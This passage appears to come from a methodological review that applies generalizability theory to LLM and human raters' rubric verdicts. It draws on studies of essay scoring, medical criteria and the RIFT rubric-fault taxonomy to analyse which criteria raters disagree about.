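Mean squares work best when the table has no gaps. For incomplete tables, researchers fit a mixed model, which estimates the components by likelihood from whatever verdicts exist. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses restricted maximum likelihood (REML) for this, the standard method in widely used statistical software. Neither mean squares nor a mixed model can make up for having few raters. With two raters, an estimate of severity differences rests on a single comparison, however many responses they mark.

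Met-or-unmet verdicts also cause a problem because the model adds effects together, but a stricter rater doesn't lower every verdict by the same amount. In the earlier example of two raters who rank 100 answers identically but pass 50 and 30 of them, raters account for 8% of the variance estimated from the mean squares, and response by rater accounts for 32%, although the raters differ only in severity. A large response-by-rater component may therefore reflect a difference in severity rather than in how raters rank the answers. The direction of the disagreements again helps to distinguish the two.

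A logistic mixed model avoids this problem by adding the effects on the log-odds scale, as the many-facet Rasch model does. Its variance components describe log-odds, but a reward uses the verdicts, so researchers may want to fit a linear model as well. Messing compared the two models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models. Differences between questions accounted for about 72% of the variance in the linear model and 71% in the logistic one, but prompt wording accounted for 2.7% in the linear model and 6.1% in the logistic one.

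### Criteria as a fixed facet

Adding criteria to the model gives three main effects, three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction, plus the variation between runs:

| Component | What a large value means |
|---|---|
| Response | Some answers meet more criteria than others |
| Criterion | Some criteria are easier to meet, as referral is |
| Rater | Some raters are stricter across the whole rubric |
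| Response by criterion | Answers have different strengths, such as a clear warning in a cold tone |
| Response by rater | A rater favors certain answers on every criterion |
| Criterion by rater | A rater is strict on one criterion, as a pharmacist might be on warnings |
| Response by criterion by rater | Raters read a criterion differently, depending on the answer |
| Run | A rater changes its own verdict |

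This analysis averages over criteria, so it can hide a weak one. In the painkiller data, the two components that involve both responses and raters would sum to about 0.07, which is more than three times the value for the alcohol warning and less than half the value for tone.

Analysts must also decide whether to treat the criteria as a random or fixed facet, a question that rarely comes up with raters. The members of a random facet are a sample from a larger set, so another study would draw different ones, whereas a fixed facet keeps the same members every time. Criteria are fixed if a developer will reuse the rubric word for word, and closer to a random sample if a language model writes a new rubric for each evaluation. At least one facet must be random, because otherwise every replication would be identical and the error would be zero by definition.

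Treating the scored qualities as fixed rather than random can raise the estimated reliability. In *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, Huebner, Skar and Huang analyzed 419 texts by Norwegian schoolchildren that two trained raters had scored on eight qualities, such as organization and spelling. The reliability of the average score was 0.89 with random qualities and 0.95 with fixed ones. A child who organizes a text well but spells badly would get a different average from another set of qualities. The random analysis counts such differences as error, while the fixed analysis counts them as part of what the scores should measure.

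Researchers can analyze each criterion separately, as in the painkiller example, or use the multivariate form of the theory, which also estimates the covariances between criteria. In the Norwegian data, the multivariate analysis revealed a problem that the combined analysis had missed. The rater component was zero when averaged over the eight qualities, but it was 0.21 on one quality and at most 0.04 on the others. Raters differed in strictness on that quality, but their smaller differences on the other qualities were partly in the opposite direction, so the differences canceled out in the average. Huebner and colleagues describe all eight rater components as close to zero, although their table lists the 0.21. With one rater, the absolute reliability of scores on that quality would be only about 0.56.

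The covariances also show whether two criteria measure the same thing. Two of the eight qualities had an estimated correlation of 1.00 after correction for measurement error, so their error-free scores would rank the texts identically.

Finally, the multivariate form gives the reliability of a weighted total, such as a rubric reward. If *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of criterion *j* and the weights sum to one, the variance of the total is

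$$\sigma^2_C=\sum_j\sum_k w_j\,w_k\,\sigma_{jk}$$

where *σ<sub>jk</sub>* is the covariance between criteria *j* and *k*, or the variance of the criterion when *j* and *k* are the same. Researchers apply the formula once to the response components and once to the error components. If a judge's errors on different criteria tend to go in the same direction, their covariances are positive, and averaging over many criteria removes less error than one might expect.

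### Relative and absolute coefficients

The theory has two reliability coefficients because scores have two main uses. The relative coefficient, also called the generalizability coefficient, applies when only the differences between responses matter. For *n<sub>r</sub>* raters who each mark every response *n<sub>t</sub>* times, it is

$$E\rho^2=\frac{\sigma^2_i}{\sigma^2_i+\sigma^2_\delta},\qquad \sigma^2_\delta=\frac{\sigma^2_{ir}}{n_r}+\frac{\sigma^2_t}{n_r n_t}$$

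The absolute coefficient, or index of dependability, applies when the score itself matters, for instance because a response must reach a pass mark. It adds severity differences to the error:

$$\Phi=\frac{\sigma^2_i}{\sigma^2_i+\sigma^2_\Delta},\qquad \sigma^2_\Delta=\frac{\sigma^2_r}{n_r}+\sigma^2_\delta$$

When one judge scores all the rollouts for a prompt in a GRPO training step, the relative coefficient matters most, because GRPO subtracts the group's average score. The absolute coefficient matters when comparing two models scored by different judges.

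Adding raters reduces every error term in the formulas, while adding runs by the same rater reduces only the last. On the tone criterion above, both coefficients are 0.30 with one rater and one run. Adding a second run raises them to 0.32, and adding a second rater instead raises them to 0.46.

How raters are assigned to essays also affects reliability. In Brennan's example, each student writes three essays, and the same two raters score all three. The relative coefficient is 0.74 and the absolute coefficient is 0.68. Giving each essay its own pair of raters takes the same number of scores but raises the relative coefficient to 0.76, because individual raters' quirks are averaged over six raters instead of two.

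### A decision study on the essay audit

*LLM Judges as Raters* reports variance components from real data that can be used in such a calculation. Twelve LLM judges from four providers each scored 977 practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times at a temperature of 0.7. The essays were written in response to eight prompts. Each essay could receive up to 200 points on each of five competencies, for a total score between 0 and 1,000.

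| Component | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 836 | 3.5% |
| Essay (within prompt) | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Judge | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge by prompt | 245 | 1.0% |
| Judge by essay | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Repeat | 1,877 | 7.8% |

The judge component is more than twice as large as the repeat component, so the choice of judge affects an essay's score more than the choice of run. The judge-by-essay component is nearly as large as the judge component. Correcting for each judge's severity would therefore leave much of the disagreement.

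The audit does not report relative and absolute coefficients for the whole panel, but anyone can calculate them from these components. If the object of measurement is an essay together with its prompt, its variance is 836 + 13,716 = 14,552. For one judge and one run, the absolute error is the sum of the other four components, 9,641, and the absolute coefficient is 14,552/(14,552 + 9,641) = 0.60. The same calculation for other designs gives:

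| Design | Relative coefficient | Absolute coefficient | Absolute standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, one run | 0.72 | 0.60 | 98 |
| One judge, three runs | 0.77 | 0.63 | 92 |
| One judge, unlimited runs | 0.80 | 0.65 | 88 |
| Three judges, one run each | 0.89 | 0.82 | 57 |
| Six judges, one run each | 0.94 | 0.90 | 40 |

Scoring each essay three times with one judge raises the absolute coefficient by 0.03, while scoring it once with each of three judges raises it by 0.22. Even unlimited runs by one judge would raise it far less than adding a second and third judge.

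The audit's own coefficient looks much better. Nine of the twelve judges reached at least 0.80 with a single run, and the other three did so with two. This is a self-consistency coefficient, which divides the essay variance by itself plus the judge's own repeat variance:

$$\phi(k)=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}+\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}/k}$$

Here *k* is the number of runs. With the panel's average repeat variance, the formula gives 0.88 for one run. The formula leaves out the judge, judge-by-prompt and judge-by-essay components, so the 0.88 indicates whether the same judge would score the essays similarly again, while the 0.60 indicates whether a different judge would score them similarly.

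The figures in the table are based on the assumption that the judges are a random sample from the population of interest. Five of the twelve judges were versions of Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, which may resemble one another more than judges from different developers do. The essay component also includes any mistake that all the judges share, such as overrating long essays, so shared mistakes raise the coefficients.

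### Severity, version changes and halo

The judge variance component of 4,048 corresponds to a standard deviation of 64 points. The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored essays 30 points above the human reference on average, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points below it. The twelve judges' correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer choosing a judge by correlation would not have seen this difference in severity.

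*LLM Judges as Raters* also tested eleven of the judges on English essays that two trained people had scored. The two people's average scores differed by about 1% of the score range, while the judges' averages differed by 15% to 33%. The standard deviation of severity allows a fairer comparison, because a range over eleven judges will naturally be wider than a gap between two people. It was still 8 to 15 times larger among the judges.

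When an exam has a pass mark, a severe judge can wrongly fail many essays. With a pass mark of 600 on the Brazilian exam, one strict judge, Amazon's Nova Lite, wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Subtracting its average error, estimated from 100 essays with human scores, cut this to 10%, although it then wrongly passed 16%. The correction removes the judge component but leaves the judge-by-essay component. Severity can also vary with essay quality. On two of the four sets of English essays, judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, while the third set showed no such pattern and the fourth showed the reverse.

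New versions of a model can change its severity as well. The audit compared five pairs of older and newer models, and all five differed by more than chance would explain:

| Change of model | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

A developer who changed from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 during a project would see scores fall by 133 points on the same essays. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would usually detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest would take about 100 essays. All the judges ran on one hosting platform, so changes in its software may have contributed to the shifts.

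The repeat component depends partly on the sampling temperature. When the judges rescored a sample of essays at temperature zero, their repeat variance fell by 38% to 100%, depending on the judge, while average severity moved by no more than 9 points. Lowering the temperature therefore makes a judge look more reliable without bringing it closer to other judges.

The audit measured the halo effect, in which a judge's general impression of an essay influences the separate scores, by calculating how strongly a judge's scores on the five competencies still correlated after a model accounted for essay quality and judge severity. Six cheaper judges scored 125 essays twice, once with all the competencies in a single call and once with a separate call for each. Separate calls cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16, and the halo effect fell for five of the six judges. This is a reason to score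 each rubric criterion in its own call, although doing so requires more calls.

It is still unclear whether language-model judges show more halo than people. The planned comparison suggested that they do, but the judges and people scored different exams. When both scored the same English essays on the same qualities, no judge showed more halo than the worse of the two human raters.

### Human and model raters by scoring domain

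The essay audit analyzed only total scores, so it can't show which criteria caused the disagreement. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) estimated variance components separately for each scoring domain. Thirty students of Mandarin each wrote two stories and two emails for tasks from an Advanced Placement exam. Two trained human raters and seven language models, from GPT-3.5 to o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored each text from 0 to 6 overall and on three domains: task completion, delivery and language use.

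With two stories, two emails and two raters, the relative coefficient for overall scores was 0.81 for people and 0.71 for models. The models differed less from one another in severity than the people did, but disagreed more about which students wrote better. The table shows the variance components by domain, averaged over stories and emails. In it, rater disagreement combines the student-by-rater component with the residual, which includes random noise.

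| Domain | Raters | Student | Student by task | Rater disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | People | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Task completion | Models | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Delivery | People | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Delivery | Models | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Language use | People | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Language use | Models | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.43 |

In every domain, models disagreed with one another two to three times as much as people did. Task completion had slightly higher coefficients than the other two domains. The variance components suggest that this is because students differed more in whether they completed the task. Song and colleagues suggest that its criteria may be more objective, but neither the models nor the people agreed better on task completion, and the people agreed slightly less.

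The study also shows that treating a facet as fixed can make scores look more reliable. For emails, the average correlation between two models' scores on a single task was 0.65. The coefficient fell to 0.29 when the calculation treated the task as one of many that the student might have received. The first figure measures how closely models agree about this email, and the second measures how well one model's score for one email reflects the student's email writing in general.

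Mixed panels gave more reliable scores than panels of models alone. For example, one person and two models were more reliable than three models. On emails, however, adding a second model to a panel of one person and one model lowered reliability, because the person's score then counted for only a third of the average. All these estimates are imprecise because they come from only 30 students and two human raters. The models are also now old.

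### Decision studies for benchmarks

A benchmark usually reports an average over many responses, and this changes which components matter. Messing analyzed three judges' safe-or-unsafe ratings of 141 responses to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. The judge component made up 43.8% of the error variance of the average, and the item-by-judge component made up 16.7%. Prompt wording contributed less than 0.5% by itself, but differences in how judges reacted to the wordings contributed another 12.4%.

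The decision study compared 360 possible designs. Using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error of the average by 49% but cost nine times as much. The largest design, with five wordings, three judges and eight runs, cost 120 times as much as the original and reduced the error by only another 5%.

These results do not carry over directly to a reward. Random changes between runs contributed less than 0.5% of the error because they average out over 141 items, but a single rollout's reward depends on one set of verdicts, so the changes don't average out.

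The results also depend on which conditions the researcher includes. In the MMLU analysis, Messing left out a prompt that didn't ask for a letter answer, which led to many cut-off replies. Including it and marking those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of variance from under 3% to 70%.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, makes the same point about judges. Here the objects of measurement are the systems under comparison, and the judges score their answers from 0 to 5. If only one judge scores a benchmark, more questions can't reduce the system-by-judge component, so the relative coefficient has a ceiling:

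$$\lim_{n_{\text{items}}\to\infty}E\rho^2=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{system}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{system}}+\sigma^2_{\text{system}\times\text{judge}}}$$

For questions from MT-Bench, the ceiling was 0.60 with a panel of nine judges that included a deliberately weak model and an outdated one, and 0.80 with only the six current models. To reach a coefficient of 0.80 with 30 questions, a developer would need 25 judges like those in the first panel but only five like those in the second. A coefficient is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher says which judges it covers.

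Anand also found that judges disagreed about twice as much across model families as within them, after adjusting for how each judge used the scale. Three judges from one developer may therefore provide less independent information than three from different developers.

### Facets held constant

A study can estimate the variance due to a facet, such as the judge or the prompt, only if that facet varies. If one judge marks every response under one prompt, the judge's errors merge into the remaining variance components. Errors the judge repeats across criteria on one response are counted as response variance, errors it repeats across responses on one criterion are counted as criterion variance, and the rest go into the residual.

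*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* reports a KR-20 of about 0.52 for both the judge's verdicts and the error-free ones. The data were 180 short science answers with ten possible claims each, built so that the correct verdicts were known. The judge was wrong on 4.7% of verdicts, but KR-20 was about the same because it uses only the variation between responses and between criteria and has no term for the judge.

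The near-identical values were partly a coincidence. If the same number of errors had been independent, KR-20 would have averaged 0.47. The judge's errors clustered within responses, which made its verdicts on different criteria more alike and raised KR-20 above that level. In simulations with the error rate held at 4.7%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers differed in their number of claims. Judges with error rates of 10% and 20% could get almost the same KR-20 if the second marked a more varied set of answers.

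Isolating the judge's contribution requires either gold labels or a design that varies the judge or its prompt. *Three Ways* proposes having the judge mark the same responses under several wordings of its instructions. This works even for a judge that always gives the same verdict under a fixed wording and so has perfect test-retest consistency. In simulations of such a judge, the design recovered the variance from wording correctly on average, and the absolute coefficient averaged 0.87 instead of 1. However, three wordings were too few for a precise estimate, and coefficients from single simulated studies mostly ranged from 0.67 to 0.99.

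The essay audit provides some evidence that rubric wording matters. Rewording the Portuguese rubric left the order of the judges from lenient to strict mostly unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Rewording the English rubric changed the order more, with a correlation of only 0.56.

A facet can also stay constant by accident. In Anand's study, 99.8% of repeated requests initially returned a stored copy of the first reply, so the variance component for repeats was zero. A check of the response identifiers revealed the copies.

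## Which criteria human and model raters disagree about

If developers knew which kinds of criteria divide raters, they could avoid writing them. Borgohain and Mariathas looked for such patterns in HealthBench's 60,896 physician verdicts. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, where a case is one response marked on one criterion. Knowing which of the 34 criteria a case involved helped surprisingly little in predicting disagreement.

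### The criterion's share of the variance

Borgohain and Mariathas first fitted a mixed model to the verdicts, with components for the criterion and the physician:

| Component | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The 15.8% reflects differences in pass rates between criteria and has little to do with reliability. If nearly every answer recommends consulting a pharmacist and only half warn against alcohol, the criterion component will be large even if two physicians agree on every verdict.

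They then analyzed whether the physicians on a case disagreed. The criterion explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variance in disagreement, depending on the model.

This percentage is low partly because most cases have only two physicians, who either split or don't, so chance produces most of the variance whatever the criterion. One of the linear models gave a share of 3.9%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points between criteria. With an average disagreement rate of 23%, a criterion one standard deviation below the average would split physicians about 15% of the time, and one above it 31% of the time. A developer would want to know about a difference that large, although some of it comes from pass rates, since physicians seldom split on a criterion that nearly every response meets.

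### What the residual contains

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the 81.8% residual as a mixture of pattern noise, where physicians react differently to a particular case, and occasion noise, where a physician would give a different verdict on another day. But their model has no component for the response, so the residual also includes real differences between responses that the physicians agree on.

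Roughly two-thirds of the residual variance is disagreement between physicians, and the rest is agreement about which responses are better. This rough estimate comes from the disagreement rate. Two physicians differ on about 22% of cases, and for met-or-unmet verdicts the variance within a case is half that rate, or 0.11. Differences in physicians' general severity account for only 0.004 of this. By the same figures, chance-corrected agreement on a typical criterion is about 0.3, which is low for verdicts that often serve as gold labels.

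Nobody can divide the disagreement further into pattern noise and occasion noise, because no physician marked the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who saw an atypical case again repeated their diagnosis 53% of the time. From this, they suggest occasion noise could make up 20% to 40% of the residual.

The physicians' backgrounds explained almost none of their disagreement. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. None of the 300 pairwise comparisons between medical specialties showed a significant difference. Physicians also disagreed no less within their own specialty. However, Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer specialties from the cases each physician received, so they could easily have missed an effect.

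### Borderline responses, evaluative wording and missing context

Physicians disagreed most about responses of middling quality. Disagreement was 38.5% for responses with an average pass rate below 50% and 1.9% for those above 94%, and a fitted curve peaked between the extremes. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because physicians who nearly always mark a response "met" can rarely disagree about it. When Borgohain and Mariathas excluded the case in question from the calculation of a response's quality, the effect remained but explained only 3% of the variation.

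Three language models classified the requirements in each criterion as factual, procedural or evaluative. Physicians disagreed more often about criteria with more evaluative wording. Raising the share of evaluative requirements by one standard deviation would increase a disagreement rate of 22.5% to about 26%. A criterion's length made no detectable difference.

The wording model explained only 1.2% of the variation between cases, but no feature of the wording can explain more than the criterion as a whole, which explains about 4% in the linear models. Comparing the 34 criteria with one another is a fairer test. Across those criteria, the correlation between evaluative wording and disagreement was 0.31 (p = 0.07). Wording would therefore account for about a tenth of the differences between criteria, though the sample is too small to rule out a correlation of zero.

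Missing context had a larger effect. In a separate process, physicians had labeled some of the prompts according to whether they involved uncertainty and whether more information could resolve it:

| Type of prompt | Cases | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only uncertainty that more information can't resolve | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Some uncertainty that more information could resolve | 3,420 | 28.0% |

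Suppose a patient asks about drinking alcohol with "my painkiller" but doesn't name the drug. One physician might accept a general warning, while another might expect the answer to ask which drug. Unsettled medical questions did not have this effect, possibly because physicians can agree that an answer states the evidence is unclear even if they disagree about the evidence.

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that filling gaps in the prompts is the most promising way to reduce disagreement, but their comparison is observational and they report no adjustment for the criterion. Criteria about seeking context had the highest disagreement, at 30.0%, and physicians may apply them more often to prompts that lack context. The labels explained only 3.4% of the variation. Attempts to predict disagreement from the text of the prompt, response and criterion did little or no better than guessing.

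### Referral and embellishment in replies about psychosis

Smaller studies have found much larger differences between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) tests seven yes-or-no criteria for replies to people with symptoms of psychosis. Four language models each answered 16 messages adapted from published case descriptions. Two people marked the 64 responses and settled their disagreements by discussion. Three language-model judges then marked the same responses, and their majority verdict counted as the verdict of a "jury".

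The jury's kappa with the human consensus was 0.74 over all seven criteria. It was 0.97 on whether the response fails to suggest professional help, and the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the consensus perfectly on that criterion. It was only 0.34 on whether the response embellishes the user's delusion.

With 64 responses, a kappa of 0.34 has a 95% margin of error of at least 0.2, while a kappa of 0.97 corresponds to about one disagreement. The gap between these two criteria is therefore too large to be sampling error, but a gap of 0.1 or 0.2 between two of the others could easily be. The responses also reply to only 16 different messages, so the effective sample size is smaller than 64.

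Reese and colleagues suggest that embellishment is harder to judge because it is abstract. It may also be harder because the criterion covers several behaviors (encouraging the delusion, giving advice in line with it, embellishing it and expanding on it), and two raters could focus on different ones. The two human raters had a kappa of 0.80 before their discussion, but that figure pools all seven criteria, so it doesn't show whether they also found embellishment difficult.

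### The same criteria on advice and on violence

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* shows how much a criterion's reliability can depend on the responses. Six judges applied the same six yes-or-no criteria to GPT-4o Mini's responses to two kinds of request. One set contained 300 requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance. The other contained 56 requests involving violence, crime and other overt harms. Krippendorff's alpha between the judges, for the English responses, was:

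| Criterion | Advice | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Helpful | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Refuses | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Gives warnings | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Explains its decision | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Culturally sensitive | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The wording and the judges were the same in both columns, but agreement on safety was about zero for advice and fairly good for violence. Only cultural sensitivity had a low alpha in both, so it is the criterion most likely to be unclear in itself.

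The judges disagreed about whether advice was safe at least partly because they applied different standards. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice as unsafe on the ground that a language model should not advise people in regulated fields, while the other judges passed most of it. Haiku applied this standard fairly consistently, and its ratings across ten paraphrases of each response agreed with an alpha of 0.65. Gemma's alpha was 0.63, but two of the six judges had values below 0.15.

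The alpha of 0.40 for refusal on advice is not informative. The judges agreed on 99.8% of pairs of verdicts because almost no response refused, so the coefficient depends on only three or four "refuses" verdicts out of about 1,800. The samples are also less varied than their sizes suggest. The 300 advice requests are variations on 50 originals, and the 56 other requests come from 39. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 in the table are therefore not reliable, but the differences for safety and helpfulness are much larger.

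### Importance and subject matter in Autorubric

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents a software framework for grading with rubrics, tests whether raters agree on the criteria that matter most. The test used 65 questions about AI research with a total of 931 criteria, weighted 1 for useful details, 2 for supporting points and 3 for core findings. Three research systems each wrote a report for every question, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-3-Flash both marked the reports, which gave 2,793 pairs of verdicts.

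| Research system | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | All criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Gemini | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Grok 3 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| All systems | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The judges' kappa was somewhat lower on minor details than on supporting points. The 381 pairs for core findings are too few to tell whether agreement on them differs from either. Agreement varied more by research system than by criterion weight. The judges agreed most on Grok 3, whose reports were clearly the weakest, and least on Gemini, whose reports scored highest. This somewhat supports the idea that raters agree more when a response plainly fails.

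Severity also contributed. In 452 of the 600 disagreements, Gemini-3-Flash marked the criterion as met and Claude marked it as unmet.

Rao and Callison-Burch also sorted the criteria by keywords in their wording. A criterion can belong to several groups or to none of these four:

| Kind of criterion | Pairs of verdicts | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Critical analysis | 513 | 27.9% |
| Depth | 84 | 14.3% |
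| Quantitative | 30 | 36.7% |
| Enumeration | 27 | 14.8% |
| All criteria | 2,793 | 21.5% |

Only critical analysis has a reasonably large sample. The 30 quantitative pairs come from ten criteria applied to three systems. Even if the pairs were independent, the true disagreement rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 54%, so there is no good evidence that judges struggle with numbers. The low rate for enumeration is based on four disagreements.

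### A countable criterion in a retrieval study

Cochran (2026), in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, compared two systems that answer questions from a collection of 24 research papers. One retrieves passages from the papers, and the other browses a wiki that a language model compiled from them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 26 answers from 1 to 10 on four criteria:

| Criterion | Rank correlation between judges |
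|---|---|
| Connects findings from at least two papers | 0.81 |
| Organizes the answer as a unified whole | 0.65 |
| Names contradictory findings | 0.41 |
| Grounds its claims in the sources | 0.04 |

A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.62 to 0.91 for the highest correlation and −0.36 to 0.42 for the lowest. The sample is therefore large enough to distinguish the highest correlation from the lowest, but not to rank the two criteria in between.

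The criterion with the highest correlation is the only one defined by something judges can count, and Cochran suggests that a criterion's design can affect how reliably judges apply it. But Cochran notes that the study can't show that concreteness is the cause, because it compared only four criteria and they also differed in other ways.

The correlation between the judges' scores depends partly on how much the answers varied. On connecting papers, both judges scored the wiki's answers more than four points higher than the other system's, so the answers fell into two distinct groups. On grounding, Gemini scored most of the wiki's answers close to 10, which left little variation to correlate with the other judge's scores. The judges also disagreed about which system was better grounded.

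### Are concrete criteria more reliable?

These studies seem to support a common explanation that raters agree on concrete criteria and disagree on vague or holistic ones. Referral is a more concrete criterion than embellishment, and connecting two papers is more concrete than being well grounded. Critical analysis and evaluative wording were both associated with more disagreement.

Another result from the retrieval study supports this. Instead of rating the grounding of whole answers, two people checked whether the cited passages supported each of 100 individual claims. They agreed on 94, with a kappa of 0.81. However, comparing this result with the whole-answer ratings also means comparing people with models. An automated scorer that checked the same claims agreed with one person on only 69 and with the other on only 65, so narrowing the question did not make the model agree closely with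 human raters.

Other results don't fit the explanation. Rao and Callison-Burch built a set of 100 artificial chatbot conversations with planned strengths and weaknesses, and a second annotation pass covered 50 of them. Agreement with the original labels was highest on how natural the response sounded (weighted kappa 0.87) and much lower on how specific it was (0.57). Naturalness isn't a more concrete quality than specificity, but the conversations included deliberately robotic replies, which are easy to recognize.

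Raters can also disagree about a criterion that sounds precise because of how it relates to another criterion in the rubric. In a set of chemistry exam answers, one criterion gives credit for a full explanation of how potential energy relates to ionization energy, and another gives half as much credit for a partial explanation. Gemini-3-Flash agreed with the human graders on the partial-explanation criterion for only 5 of 32 answers, for a kappa of −0.39. The graders probably treated the two criteria as alternatives and marked "partial" only when the explanation was incomplete. Gemini-3-Flash saw each criterion separately, so it could reasonably mark a full explanation as meeting both.

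With about 30 answers per criterion, most other comparisons in the chemistry data are too imprecise to use. For example, a criterion with a kappa of 0.45 had a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.82. The interval for the partial explanation, however, lies entirely below zero.

The strongest evidence against relying on detailed criteria comes from *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), in which six judges scored answers to 12 questions from Taiwanese national exams under three conditions. The intraclass correlation between judges was 0.880 when they had detailed criteria with defined levels and the official answer, where one existed. It was 0.888 when they had the official answer alone. With neither, the correlation fell to 0.628 and scores rose by an average of 7% of full marks.

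The judges' ability to check an answer mattered most. Without the official answer, they could still tell good answers to a mathematics question from bad ones, because they could solve the problem themselves. On questions they could check only against the official answer, removing it shrank the spread between the best and worst answers to about a third of its original size.

Removing the detailed criteria made a small difference, increasing the average gap between the highest and lowest judges' scores from 12% to 15% of full marks. The experiment was small, with a single scoring pass and no human markers. Most of its 12 questions have a right answer, though three had no official one. On the essay questions, the judges gave all the writers nearly the same score in every condition, so we can't draw conclusions from this experiment about a criterion such as tone.

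Lin also shows how a reliability coefficient can mislead. On six other questions with no published scoring criteria, the intraclass correlation was 0.47, but the judges disagreed no more in absolute terms than on questions with detailed rubrics. The coefficient was low because their scores for different answers were about five times closer together than on those questions. Someone comparing criteria by their coefficients alone could blame a criterion's wording when the low coefficient comes from a lack of variety in the answers.

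A criterion can therefore be "concrete" in at least three ways. Raters may understand it in the same way, they may have the information they need to check it, and the responses may clearly differ on it. The referral criterion in the psychosis study was probably concrete in all three ways. "States the correct maximum dose" has a clear meaning, but a rater who doesn't know the dose can only guess whether a response meets it.

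Vagueness is also hard to measure. The three models that classified the HealthBench criteria as evaluative or not had a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.43 with one another. Classification errors would make the link between evaluative wording and disagreement look weaker than it is.

### The RIFT classification of rubric failures

*RIFT*, short for Rubric Failure Taxonomy, replaces the single contrast between concrete and vague with a list of specific faults. Researchers developed it by having experts criticize real rubrics and grouping the criticisms until no new kinds appeared. In the later version by Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, three of the nine faults concern reliability:

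| Fault | Meaning | Example for the painkiller question |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Evaluative words with no examples or rules | "Reassuring in tone" |
| Ungrounded verification | A checkable fact with no reference answer or procedure | "States the correct maximum dose" |
| Non-atomic | Several requirements in one criterion | "Warns against alcohol and recommends a pharmacist" |

This scheme fits some of the cases above. The embellishment criterion is non-atomic, and judges without Lin's official answers are doing ungrounded verification. The scheme has no obvious category for the chemistry criterion that depends on another criterion.

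The other six faults concern whether the rubric measures the right thing. They are missing criteria, redundant criteria, overly rigid requirements, requirements that don't match the task, criteria that a response can satisfy by padding, and badly chosen weights. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which applies RIFT to medical benchmarks, separates faults in single criteria from faults in whole rubrics. Missing criteria, for example, can't be detected from the reliability of individual criteria, because raters give no verdicts on them.

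Such faults can make raters much less accurate. In *RubricBench* (2026), people chose the better of two answers with 92.0% accuracy when they used human-written rubrics, but only 61.0% when they used model-generated ones. Guessing would give 50%. These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show whether people also disagreed with one another more when they used the model-generated rubrics.

Two tests have evaluated RIFT's automatic signals. The original version, which covered eight kinds of rubric fault, compared automatic measures with human annotators' labels. The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.86. The annotators agreed with each other on 87% of labels, with an average kappa of 0.64, so even people who are given definitions sometimes disagree about whether a rubric has a particular fault.

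Aich and colleagues inserted faults into 60 expert-written rubrics and tested whether 17 numerical signals could identify which of eight faults was present. The signals included ratings by simulated experts of how essential each criterion was. A simple classifier using these signals identified the right fault 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8 was given the rubrics themselves and asked to name the fault or report that there was none. It was right 56.7% of the time, but it classified only 18% of the intact rubrics as sound and missed all 60 cases of ungrounded verification.

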